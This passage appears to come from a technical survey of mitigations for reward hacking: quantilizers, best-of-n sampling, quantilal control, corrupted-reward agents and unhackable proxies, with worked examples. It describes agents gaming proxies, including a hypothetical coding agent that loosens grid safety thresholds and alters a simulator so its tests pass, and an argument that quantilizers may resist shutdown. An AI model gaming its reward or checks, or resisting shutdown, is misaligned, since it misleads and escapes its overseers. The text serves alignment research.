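Suppose human editors recommend a celebrity story 4% of the time, a quiz 10%, a news report 36% and a documentary 50%, and the proxy ranks them in that order from best to worst. A 10% quantilizer (q = 0.1) shows the celebrity story 40% of the time, since 0.04/0.1 = 0.4. The quiz fills the other six of the ten percentage points, so the quantilizer shows it 60% of the time. It never shows the news report or the documentary. With q = 1 it would imitate the editors exactly, and as q approaches 0 it would show only the celebrity story.

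### The bound on hidden cost

Write p(a) for the probability of action a under the base distribution and Q(a) for its probability under the quantilizer. By step 3, Q(a) is never more than p(a)/q. Now let c(a) be the hidden cost of action a, where c can be any function that is never negative. Multiplying both sides by c(a) and adding up over all the actions gives

Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ (1/q) Σ p(a) c(a).

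The quantilizer's expected cost is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution. The designers do not need to know c, and the proof assumes nothing about how the proxy relates to c.

If c is set to 1 for catastrophic actions and 0 for all others, the expected cost is the probability of a catastrophe. If people would cause a catastrophe with a probability of one in a million, a 1% quantilizer would cause one with a probability of at most one in 10,000. If c is instead the size of the proxy's error, and this averages k under the base distribution, the bound guarantees that the quantilizer's expected true utility is at least its expected proxy score minus k/q.

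In a worked example, 1,000 equally likely actions have proxy scores from 1 to 1,000. The top-scoring action has a hidden harm of 1,000, and the others have none. True utility is the proxy score minus the hidden harm.

| Agent | Expected proxy score | Expected hidden cost | Expected true utility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base distribution | 500.5 | 1 | 499.5 |
| 50% quantilizer | 750.5 | 2 | 748.5 |
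| 10% quantilizer | 950.5 | 10 | 940.5 |
| 1% quantilizer | 995.5 | 100 | 895.5 |
| Maximizer | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |

The quantilizers' costs are exactly 1/q because the harmful action is at the top of the ranking. Designers who knew only that the base distribution's expected cost was at most 1 could compute the last column as a worst case. The guarantee is highest, at about 956, when q is about 4.5%.

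A quantilizer has the highest expected proxy score of any agent that guarantees an expected cost of at most 1/q times the base distribution's for every non-negative cost function. For each action, one such function is 1 for that action and 0 for the rest, so an agent with this guarantee cannot choose any action more than 1/q times as often as the base distribution does. Within these limits, the agent gets the highest expected proxy score by doing what a quantilizer does, which is to choose the highest-scoring action as often as its limit allows, then the next highest, and so on until the probabilities add up to 1.

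### When imitation or maximization has the better guarantee

*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) compares quantilizers with agents that imitate the base distribution or maximize the proxy. In Carey's model, true utility is the proxy plus an unknown implicit reward, which covers whatever the designer left out and averages at least −k under the base distribution. This bound reflects the idea that a good teacher demonstrates anything the instructions leave out.

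Which agent has the best guarantee depends on how good or bad the implicit reward can be:

| Limit on the implicit reward | Agent with the best guarantee |
| --- | --- |
| Never above some fixed level | Quantilizer, with a suitable q |
| Never below some fixed level | Imitator or maximizer |
| No limit either way | Imitator |

Hidden benefits matter because they can offset harm in the average. Suppose k is 1 and the implicit reward can be as high as 5. The reward could be 5 for the lower-ranked 90% of the base distribution and −55 for the top 10%, which averages to −1 (0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 55). A 10% quantilizer would then lose 55, compared with at most 10 without hidden benefits. If the benefits have no upper limit, the possible loss is also unlimited.

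If the implicit reward can never be below −c, the worst case for any quantilizer with q below 1 is that everything it might choose has an implicit reward of −c, while other actions make up the average. The quantilizer then gets its average proxy score minus c. A maximizer is guaranteed the highest proxy score minus c, which is at least as good. An imitator is guaranteed the base distribution's average proxy score minus k, and the designers should use whichever of the two has the higher guarantee. (The printed Theorem 8 would limit every strategy to both figures at once, but the strategy with the higher guarantee exceeds the lower figure.)

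Carey also tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a proxy that an optimizer could exploit. In Mountain Car, the proxy rewarded a car for being far to the right, and the optimizer parked on a hill instead of driving to the finish. In Hopper, the proxy rewarded a one-legged robot for leaning forward, and the optimizer leaned until it fell over. In Video Pinball, the proxy was the game's score, and the optimizer trapped the ball between two bumpers, which the true objective penalized. The quantilizers learned by imitating the human demonstrations that scored highest on the proxy.

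The quantilizers beat the optimizer on all three tasks, but only the 1% quantilizer in Hopper clearly beat plain imitation. In the other two tasks, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. These results are weaker than the abstract's claim that quantilization "outperforms baselines on these tasks". Video Pinball was the only task whose implicit reward had an upper limit, a condition that in theory favours quantilization.

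The small amount of data may partly explain this. Video Pinball had 380 demonstrations, so a 1% quantilizer had about four games to learn from, compared with about 38 demonstrations in Hopper. Carey also notes that the guarantee applies to exact quantilizers, and a trained network only approximates one.

### Several choices in a row

The factor of 1/q applies to a single choice. Suppose an agent makes six decisions, each among ten equally likely options, one of which scores highest on the proxy. A hidden harm of 1,000,000 occurs only if the agent picks the top option all six times. Under the base distribution, the probability of this is one in a million, so the expected harm is 1. An agent that uses a separate 10% quantilizer for each decision always picks the top option, so the harm is 1,000,000. In general, quantilizing separately at each of T steps can make a sequence of actions (1/q)^T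 times as likely as under the base distribution.

Separate choices are safer if the total harm is the sum of each decision's cost and no decision affects later situations. Each expected cost then grows by a factor of at most 1/q, and so does their total. However, Taylor warns that this assumption can be dangerous. For example, a trading agent might buy or sell one share every minute while another computer records each sale as a 1 and each purchase as a 0 in a file, and eventually runs the file as a program. No single trade would be unusual, but together they could spell out a dangerous program.

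The agent can instead quantilize whole plans. It ranks complete sequences of actions by their total proxy score and samples from the top tenth, so no plan becomes more than ten times as likely as under the base distribution. This restores the bound but gives up much of the improvement. If the total score in the six-step example is the number of top options picked, the base distribution averages 0.6, separate 10% quantilizers score 6, and a 10% quantilizer of whole plans averages about 2.2. Sampling separately from the top 68% at each step would also keep the overall factor to about 10, since 0.68⁶ is about 0.1.

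### Quantilal control

*Computing an exact quantilal policy* (Kosoy, 2018) gives a method for finite Markov decision processes that limits how often the agent visits each state, instead of how often it takes each sequence of actions. True utility is the known reward minus an unknown, nonnegative penalty that depends only on the current state and adds up over time with discounting. The designers know an upper bound η on the reference policy's expected penalty.

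Let Z(s) be the share of discounted time that the agent's policy spends in state s, which is the state's occupancy scaled so that all the shares add up to 1. Let Z₀(s) be the same share for the reference policy. In the worst case, the whole penalty falls on the state where the agent has increased its share by the largest factor. The policy's guaranteed value is therefore

expected reward − η × (largest value of Z(s)/Z₀(s) over all states).

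A quantilal policy is one that maximizes this value. The largest ratio has the same role as 1/q in an ordinary quantilizer.

Suppose the reference policy spends 90% of its time in an ordinary state with reward 1, 9% in a good state with reward 5, and 1% in an excellent state with reward 10. Let η be 0.2, and suppose the agent can divide its time among the states however it likes. The reference policy's expected reward is 1.45, and its guaranteed value is 1.25. The quantilal policy spends 90% of its time in the good state and 10% in the excellent state, which multiplies both shares by 10. Its expected reward is 5.5, and its guaranteed value is 3.5. A maximizer would spend all its time in the excellent state, which multiplies that state's share by 100. Its expected reward would be 10, but its guaranteed value would be −10.

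Usually the environment restricts how an agent can divide its time. Kosoy therefore finds the policy with a linear program over occupancies, like the one that Zhang and colleagues use to avoid side effects. This one maximizes the guaranteed value V. Besides the environment's transition rule, it has two constraints:

- The agent never enters a state that the reference policy never visits.
- For every other state s, V is at most the expected reward minus η × Z(s)/Z₀(s).

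In each state, the agent then chooses actions in proportion to their occupancies. A computer can solve the program in polynomial time, meaning the work grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Quantilal control is therefore not fundamentally harder than ordinary optimization in these environments.

The designers need an accurate model of the environment and of the reference policy's occupancies. The hidden penalty must also depend only on the state. In the trading example, the state would have to include the whole file of past trades, and the number of possible files doubles every minute.

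### Quantilizing when the reward signal is corrupt

The designers may have no human behaviour to use as a base distribution. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) proves a bound for an agent that instead samples uniformly from states with high observed rewards. In some states the observed reward is corrupt, meaning it differs from the true reward. In the paper's example, a household robot gets the maximum observed reward by standing in the shower, because the water short-circuits its sensor.

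If any kind of corruption is possible, no agent can guarantee much. Every agent's worst-case regret, meaning its shortfall in true reward compared with the best policy, is at least half that of the worst possible agent. Everitt and colleagues therefore assume that rewards lie between 0 and 1 and that:

- at most m of the N states are corrupt;
- the agent can get from any state to any other, and can stay in any state;
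- for every number δ between 0 and 1, at most a fraction δ of the states have a reward below δ, so at least half the states have a reward of 0.5 or more.

Their agent explores until it has visited every state. It then picks a state at random from those with an observed reward of at least δ, goes there and stays. At least (1 − δ)N states qualify, so the chance of picking a corrupt one is at most m/((1 − δ)N). Otherwise the agent gets a true reward of at least δ at every step. Its average regret per step is therefore at most

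1 − δ(1 − m/((1 − δ)N)).

This limit on average regret is lowest when δ = 1 − √(m/N), where it equals 1 − (1 − √(m/N))². If 0.1% of the states are corrupt, the agent should set δ to about 0.97, and its average regret is at most about 0.06. If 4% are corrupt, the limit rises to 0.36.

The result also depends on what the agent randomizes over. If 99 actions lead to a corrupt state and one leads to a good state, an agent that picks an action at random nearly always ends up in the corrupt state, while one that picks a state at random ends up there only half the time. Sampling from high-scoring policies may likewise not help, because many of them could get their reward from the same corrupt state.

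Everitt and colleagues admit that an agent usually can't stay in one state and keep collecting a high reward. Their more general agent chooses among policies that get their rewards from separate sets of states. It still has a regret bound, but the bound is weak when the agent has to spend much of its time travelling between rewards. They also call this agent impractical because it has to estimate the value of every policy.

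They tested the simpler agent in a gridworld with one corrupt square and one, two or four good squares. A standard Q-learning agent stayed on the corrupt square almost all the time. With four good squares, it averaged a true reward of about 0.01, while quantilizing agents averaged between 0.67 and 0.77. With only one good square, the quantilizing agents averaged between 0.05 and 0.38, depending on δ, which is less than the 0.45 they would have averaged by choosing evenly between the good and the corrupt square. Every value of δ tested should have let the agents choose from the same squares, so the differences between them probably come from the implementation.

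### Best-of-n sampling

Best-of-n sampling, a widely used method for language models, has nearly the same guarantee as a quantilizer, although LessWrong's *Quantilization* page describes quantilizers as more of a theoretical tool than a design that anyone could build. The language model generates n answers to a question, a reward model (a network trained to predict human ratings) scores them, and the system returns the highest-scoring one. The language model's ordinary output is the base distribution, and the reward model is the proxy.

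The system can return an answer a only if a is among the n samples. This happens with probability at most n times the base probability p(a), since each draw produces a with probability p(a). The bound on expected cost follows as before, with n in place of 1/q. In the example with 1,000 actions, best-of-10 has an expected hidden cost of 9.96, almost the same as the 10% quantilizer's 10. Its expected proxy score is about 910, compared with the quantilizer's 950, as expected from the result that quantilizers are optimal.

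The bound weakens as n grows. If the proxy's mean squared error is ε² under the base distribution, the bound implies that it is at most nε² under best-of-n, so the average error is at most √n × ε. With ε = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the bound allows an average error of up to 0.2 with four samples and up to 1, the whole scale, with 100 samples.

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) proved in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that this growth can happen. Jain, Bhattad and Chowdhury (2026) report in *Privacy Without Regret* that the regret of best-of-n can grow roughly in proportion to √n × ε, so generating more answers can make the final answer worse. Huang and colleagues also proved a lower bound on regret for every method of sampling answers and scoring them. The bound depends on a coverage coefficient C, which measures how much a comparison policy favours answers that are rare under the base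 distribution. For a policy that samples evenly from the best tenth of the base distribution, C is 10. In the worst case, any method's regret against the comparison policy is at least ¼ × √C × ε, which is about 0.08 for this policy if ε is 0.1.

Their alternative, called inference-time pessimism, reaches this limit up to a constant factor. It uses one batch of samples to set a score threshold, then draws a new batch. It rejects new answers that score below the threshold and accepts the others with probabilities that increase with how far they exceed it. A smaller parameter β makes the method more selective. For example, if four equally likely answers score 1, 2, 3 and 4, then with β = 1 the threshold is about 1.67 and the answers' chances of being chosen are 0%, 8%, 33% and 58%. With β = 4 the chances are 16%, 22%, 28% and 34%. The best β is ε/√C, so the designers have to estimate both the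 reward model's error and the coverage coefficient.

Jain and colleagues add random noise to the scores before picking the highest. They did this partly for privacy, because the returned answers can reveal information about the people whose preferences trained the reward model. The noise also makes the selection less extreme. As n grows, the resulting policy approaches the one that maximizes the proxy minus a penalty on average divergence from the base distribution. The noise has a scale σ, and the main terms in their bound on regret are

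σC + ε²/σ + √C × ε.

The first term is large when there is too much noise, because the method ignores useful information in the scores, and the second is large when there is too little, because the method exploits errors in the proxy. The best σ is again ε/√C. If privacy requires no more noise than this, it adds nothing to the regret bound, which then matches the limit up to a constant factor. A looser privacy requirement would allow less noise, but the designers should still use this σ.

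The theorem assumes that the reward model's errors are normally distributed under the base distribution. It also requires very many samples. Jain and colleagues estimate that, for typical values, the bound starts to improve at its long-run rate only after about 10,000 samples. They therefore also developed a private version of inference-time pessimism, which avoids this problem.

In their experiments, a small language model called Phi-3-Mini generated 4,096 answers to each question in tests of mathematics and science. These are some of the changes in accuracy compared with the model's ordinary output:

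| Test and reward model | Best-of-n | With noise | Inference-time pessimism |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, Oasst | −5.2% | +0.3% | +0.9% |
| MMLU, Llama | −12.7% | +1.9% | +4.7% |
| GSM8K, Llama | +7.6% | +6.9% | +7.6% |
| MATH, Llama | +10.8% | +9.1% | +10.7% |

Best-of-n lowered accuracy in four of the twelve combinations of test and reward model, while the milder methods raised it on average in all twelve. The Llama reward model was a good proxy on two of the tests and a bad one on the third, so a proxy's success on one task doesn't guarantee that designers can optimize it as hard on another.

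### Harm that is common in the base distribution

A quantilizer limits how much more likely an action becomes than under the base distribution, so it protects best against harms that are rare under that distribution. If editors choose clickbait 10% of the time and the proxy counts clicks, a 10% quantilizer may choose only clickbait. The bound gives no protection here because it allows clickbait to become ten times as likely, and ten times 10% is 100%.

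An ordinary plan can also be dangerous. MIRI considers whether an agent with a modest goal might build a maximizer to achieve it. A quantilizer avoids this if the base distribution makes delegating the task to a maximizer very unlikely. But if the base distribution describes the actions of software engineers, who often write and run optimization programs, building a maximizer may be fairly ordinary.

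Ordinary actions may also have very large hidden consequences, both good and bad. MIRI lists this among the cases that Taylor's quantilizers handle badly. For example, if each action were equally likely to have a hidden gain or a hidden loss of 1,000, the effects would cancel out on average, but the expected loss, ignoring the gains, would still be 500. A 10% quantilizer that happened to favour the harmful actions could lose the full 1,000.

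Turner has argued that quantilizers can still tend to seek power. To see how this could happen, suppose switching off leads to one outcome, staying on leads to any of nine others, and the base distribution makes all ten equally likely. Switching off ranks first in only a tenth of the possible orderings of these outcomes, so a 10% quantilizer stays on under the other nine tenths. This result depends heavily on the base distribution. If it describes people who would accept being switched off 99% of the time, a 10% quantilizer refuses at most 10% of the time.

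The limit on harmful actions applies equally to unusually good ones. If people would have a one-in-a-million chance of finding a brilliant solution, a 1% quantilizer has at most a one-in-10,000 chance. Google DeepMind (2025) expects the loss in performance to be too large. I think this is a serious problem for anyone who wants an agent to do much better than people at long tasks. Designers have to either quantilize over whole plans, which improve slowly, or quantilize each choice separately, which soon makes the bound useless.

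To use the guarantee, designers need a base distribution with a small expected hidden cost, and a value of q for which 1/q times that cost is tolerable. They do not need to know which actions are harmful or why. However, a record of past behaviour can only put an upper limit on the risk. If designers observe 3,000 independent human decisions and none causes a catastrophe, they can be 95% confident that the probability of one is below about 0.1% per decision. That limit rises to about 1% for a 10% quantilizer and about 100% for a 0.1% quantilizer.

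## Restricting which policies the agent can choose

Quantilizing is a soft restriction, which limits how likely harmful behaviour can become without ruling it out. Designers can also remove policies from the agent's options. If the proxy and true utility never rank two of the remaining policies in opposite orders, the agent can optimize the proxy to any degree without doing harm.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) defines this condition exactly. A proxy and a true utility function are hackable on a set of policies if the set contains two policies that they rank in opposite orders. Otherwise they are unhackable, and no change of policy within the set raises the proxy while lowering true utility, though a change may still raise one and leave the other unchanged. The definition does not depend on how the agent searches for better policies, because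 training can make sudden and unpredictable jumps.

One example is a household robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which gives it eight policies. Each clean room adds 1 point of true utility. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because any policy with a higher proxy score cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which offsets the point lost if the kitchen is left dirty. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks cleaning the attic alone (1 point) above cleaning the other two rooms (2 points).

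A proxy that includes every room can also fail. If it counts all three equally, it is unhackable when their true values are 1, 1.5 and 2 points, but hackable when the kitchen is worth 3 points instead of 2, because the kitchen is then worth more than the other two rooms together.

### Why the full set of policies never works

The two-room proxy is no longer safe once the robot can randomize its actions. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores higher on the proxy than cleaning only the kitchen every time (0.5 versus 0), but its true utility is lower (0.5 versus 1).

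Theorem 1 of Skalse and colleagues covers Markov decision processes with finitely many states, all of them reachable, and at least two actions. It applies to any set of policies that contains an open set, meaning that the set includes some policy along with every policy whose action probabilities are close enough to that policy's. The set of all stochastic policies meets this condition. On any such set, a proxy and a true utility function are unhackable only if they rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same value.

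The proof uses the fact that a policy's value is a weighted sum of its occupancies:

1. The occupancies of the policies in an open set fill a small region that extends in every direction the environment allows.
2. Pick a policy in this region. The points that tie with it on the proxy form a flat surface, and so do the points that tie with it on true utility. If the two surfaces differ, they cut the region into four wedges. In one wedge the proxy is higher and true utility is lower, so the pair is hackable.
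3. An unhackable pair must therefore have the same surface. Because both values are weighted sums, the proxy and true utility then have the same ties everywhere. They also never rank two policies in opposite orders, so their rankings are identical.

In the geometry that Karwowski and colleagues use for their stopping rule, this means a proxy is hackable whenever its angle from true utility is greater than zero.

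The theorem still applies if the designer keeps only the policies that score well on the proxy, because the policies within a fixed margin of the best proxy score contain an open set, however small the margin. It also applies to the policies that choose some action with a probability of at least 99% in every state, which also contain an open set.

A hackable proxy won't necessarily be hacked, however, and Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict. It counts a complicated policy with a low proxy score and high true utility as evidence against the proxy, even if the agent would almost never find that policy. For example, a robot learning to wash dishes is unlikely to find a policy that solves climate change. Skalse and colleagues also cite experiments by Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt in which optimizing a hand-made proxy led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

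### What a finite set makes possible

The result is more encouraging for finite sets of policies, such as the eight available to the robot that cannot randomize. Theorem 2 of Skalse and colleagues states that, for any true utility function on such a set, there is an unhackable proxy that neither ranks the policies the same way nor ties them all. The theorem requires only that two of the policies have different occupancies. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) shows that this is not quite enough, and that the policies' occupancies must not all lie on one line.

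A set of two policies shows why. A proxy can rank them in the same order as true utility, rank them in the reverse order, or tie them. The reverse order makes the proxy hackable, so an unhackable proxy must either match the true ranking or tie the two policies.

The corrected condition allows the proof to turn the true reward function gradually into its opposite, which reverses every preference, without passing through a function that ties all the policies. Because there are finitely many policies, there is a first point at which some strict preference becomes a tie, and no preference has reversed by then. The proof uses the reward function at that point as the proxy.

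This existence result starts its construction from the true reward function, so it guarantees nothing about a proxy the designers already have. Designers also can't freely choose which distinctions between policies to ignore. In a world with two states and four deterministic policies, Skalse and colleagues found that reward functions can produce only 12 of the 24 strict rankings of those policies. For one of those 12, no proxy can tie the two middle policies and keep the rest of the order.

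A finite set also gives less protection if the agent's objective is right but its model of the environment is wrong. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that large policy sets have the same problem in this case, and shows by counterexample that finite sets don't always avoid it. The paper instead proposes limiting how far ahead the agent plans. For example, if rewards lie between 0 and 1, the model's probabilities for the next state are wrong by at most 1%, and the effective horizon, 1/(1 − γ), is at most 11 steps, then no policy can be more than 1 point better than another in the model but more than 1 point worse in the real environment.

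### Choosing which policy to delete

In the following example, a recommender has three policies, each of which shows only one type of item. The designers know the proxy scores. The last two columns show two possible versions of true utility, and the designers do not know which is correct.

| Policy | Proxy | True utility, case 1 | True utility, case 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Celebrity stories | 3 | 1 | 3 |
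| News | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Documentaries | 1 | 2 | 2 |

In case 1, the agent chooses celebrity stories, the worst policy. If the designers delete that policy, the proxy and true utility rank the other two in the same order, and the agent chooses news, the best policy. If the designers delete news or documentaries instead, the proxy and true utility still rank the remaining two differently, and the agent still chooses celebrity stories.

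In case 2, the agent already chooses the best policy. Deleting celebrity stories would make it choose news, so true utility would fall from 3 to 1. The proxy scores are the same in both cases, so the designers cannot use them to decide what to delete. To know that deleting celebrity stories helps, and that the remaining pair is unhackable, the designers must know that news is better than celebrity stories and at least as good as documentaries. But then they already know that news is the best policy and can tell the agent to show it.

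The deletion in case 1 also works if the agent can mix the two remaining policies, because a mixture with more news scores higher on both the proxy and true utility. There are infinitely many of these mixtures, but they form a line within the triangle of all possible mixtures, so they contain no open set.

If the designers instead cap celebrity stories at 10% of recommendations, the set of allowed policies still contains an open set, so the proxy is still hackable. But the agent then shows 10% celebrity stories and 90% news, for a true utility of 2.8 out of 3. Within the cap, no change that raises the proxy can lower true utility by as much as 0.3, while without the cap a loss of 2 is possible. Skalse and colleagues suggest an approximate version of unhackability that would allow such small losses, which seems closer to what a designer needs.

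Knowing what to delete can be hard even when the proxy is almost right. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an agent that earns a large reward at a goal but must first pass through an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. After reaching the goal, it returns to a starting state that takes a long time to leave.

Suppose the goal is worth 100 points and the agent needs 100 steps on average to leave the start. A full cycle then takes 102 steps and earns 99 points, or about 0.97 per step. If the proxy gives the intermediate state 5 points instead of −1, the agent maximizes the proxy by staying there forever, which yields the lowest possible true utility.

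Deleting the policy of staying at the intermediate state would solve the problem, since the proxy, like true utility, ranks going to the goal above waiting at the start. However, the designers would have to recognize that the intermediate state is only a means to an end, which is what the proxy gets wrong. Marklund and colleagues argue that reward functions learned from human choices tend to mistake means for ends in this way. For example, if Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream for her health, a system may infer that she likes the taste.

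### How many bits a safe proxy needs

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, by the same three researchers, considers a highly capable agent with no restriction on its policies. Each policy leads to an outcome, which may be random and can be as detailed as the whole future history of a company's software. True utility depends only on the outcome and lies between −1 and 1. The proxy carries a limited number of bits of information about true utility, and any fixed-length message from which the agent could construct the proxy must be at least that many bits long.

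The baseline is the best average true utility of an uninformed policy, one chosen without information about the environment or true utility. A humanoid robot with an untrained neural network would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but fairly harmless. A superintelligent robot that maximized a random reward function would be far more dangerous, because it could rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary goal. The paper calls performance catastrophic if average true utility is below a threshold between these two levels.

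By Theorem 1, a proxy must carry at least D/p bits to keep a fully capable agent at or above the threshold. The term p is the highest probability, averaged over possible environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any single outcome. D increases with the gap between the threshold and what the agent would achieve by maximizing an uninformed reward function.

The paper explains the result with a simple case where every outcome is either safe (worth 1) or unsafe (worth 0). The outcomes fall at random into 1/p groups, and the environment makes only one group attainable. The designers do not know which one, but the agent finds out and picks the outcome in it with the highest proxy score. The proxy therefore has to rank a safe outcome first in many different groups. If the proxy has no information about a group, the top outcome there is effectively random, so it is probably unsafe.

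If 1% of outcomes are safe, the threshold is 0.5, and there are a million groups, then D is about 2.3 bits and the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits, or about 290 kilobytes. The paper gets far larger numbers by supposing that specifying one safe outcome for a coding agent could take terabytes, and that the designers would need millions or billions of such outcomes as alternatives. The theorem proves how the requirement grows, but the size of the requirement in practice depends on these estimates.

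It also assumes that the true utilities of different outcomes are independent, so knowing the utility of one outcome doesn't help predict another's. Theorem 2 relaxes this by letting outcomes in the same group share one value, but the values of different groups are still independent. Human preferences are more regular than that. For example, someone who objects to a blackout in one city will probably object to one in another.

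Deleting bad policies one at a time may still fail. In the paper's energy grid example, a coding agent that has to reduce outages could loosen the safety thresholds that trigger protective shutdowns, then alter the simulator so that its code still passes the tests. Designers can forbid both strategies once they think of them, but a capable agent may have far more strategies than anyone can list.

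### Goldilocks' Law

Goldilocks' Law, the paper's Theorem 3, is about a constrained agent that chooses a probability distribution P over policies to maximize

λ × expected proxy score − D(P‖P₀).

P₀ gives equal probability to each of the best uninformed policies. D(P‖P₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far P is from P₀. The parameter λ sets how hard the agent optimizes. At λ = 0 the agent follows P₀, and as λ increases it concentrates on the policies with the highest proxy scores. A policy with zero probability under P₀ has zero probability at every λ, so this method also rules out some policies entirely.

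The theorem assumes finitely many policies and outcomes, and some chance that the best uninformed policies differ in true utility. Then, for any positive limit on the number of bits, some proxy within the limit and some positive λ give higher average true utility than the baseline.

The proof constructs the proxy by multiplying true utility by a small number η and adding independent random noise. A small enough η brings the information below any given limit. Average true utility equals the baseline at λ = 0, and its initial rate of increase with λ is η times the average variance in true utility among policies drawn from P₀. The assumption that these policies can differ makes the variance positive, so a small enough positive λ improves on the baseline.

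This proxy is true utility plus noise. But a proxy that omits an attribute has systematic errors, and optimizing it even slightly may do harm, as with A + B in the four-attribute recommendation example when the agent starts at the optimum.

The paper reports no experiments, but a small calculation shows how λ works. Suppose there are 1,000 policies that the designers cannot tell apart in advance, and P₀ gives each the same probability. The proxy score and true utility are both 0 for 899 of the policies and both 1 for 100 good ones. The remaining policy is catastrophic, with a proxy score of 2 and a true utility of −1.

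| λ | Average true utility | Chance of the catastrophic policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.6% |
| 2 | 0.40 | 3.2% |
| 3 | 0.48 | 12% |
| 4 | 0.27 | 32% |
| 5 | −0.19 | 58% |
| No limit | −1 | 100% |

The right λ depends on true utility. If the catastrophic policy had a proxy score of 4 instead of 2, setting λ to 2 would give an average of −0.49 instead of 0.40. If that policy were excellent, the designers would want λ as high as possible. They cannot distinguish these cases using the proxy scores alone.

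As λ rises from 0 to 3 in the table, average true utility keeps improving, but the chance of catastrophe grows more than a hundredfold. Designers who increased λ slowly and chose the value with the best average would accept roughly a one-in-ten chance of the worst policy.

### The price of a safe list

A less ambitious restriction allows only policies that the designers have checked. If every allowed policy has at least a certain true utility, the agent cannot do worse than that, whatever proxy it optimizes. The designers must judge whether each allowed policy meets this minimum, but they do not need to rank the policies or know anything about the ones they exclude.

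In the four-attribute recommendation example, suppose the designers allow only policies that lead to one of four states, each at least as good as the baseline:

| State (A, B, C, D) | Proxy A + B | True utility |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (2, 2, 6, 6) | 4 | 16 |
| (3.74, 3.74, 6, 6) | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 10 | 20 |
| (7, 7, 1, 1) | 14 | 16 |

The agent chooses (7, 7, 1, 1), so the human neither gains nor loses. If the designers delete that state too, the proxy is unhackable on the other three and the agent reaches 20. To do this, they have to know that (7, 7, 1, 1) is worse than (5, 5, 5, 5), not just that it is acceptable.

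*Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that its repaired proxy is unhackable on a set containing only a reference policy and the policy that the proxy scores highest. If the highest-scoring policy scores strictly above the reference policy, switching from the reference policy to it cannot lower true utility. The result does not cover other policies that the agent might pass through during training.

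The loss in performance is hard to measure, because nobody knows how good the excluded policies are. It is probably largest where people most want help from a capable agent. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* gives the example of a designer who rewards an agent for curing cancer but does not know how to cure it. If the designer has to approve every policy in advance, the agent can use only treatments that people already know how to evaluate. The paper suggests updating the proxy as the agent works. Its theorem about bits does not cover this approach, because the theorem assumes a proxy fixed at the start. Updating the proxy would allow a wider choice of policies, but the designers would again have to notice harm in time and the agent would have to accept correction.
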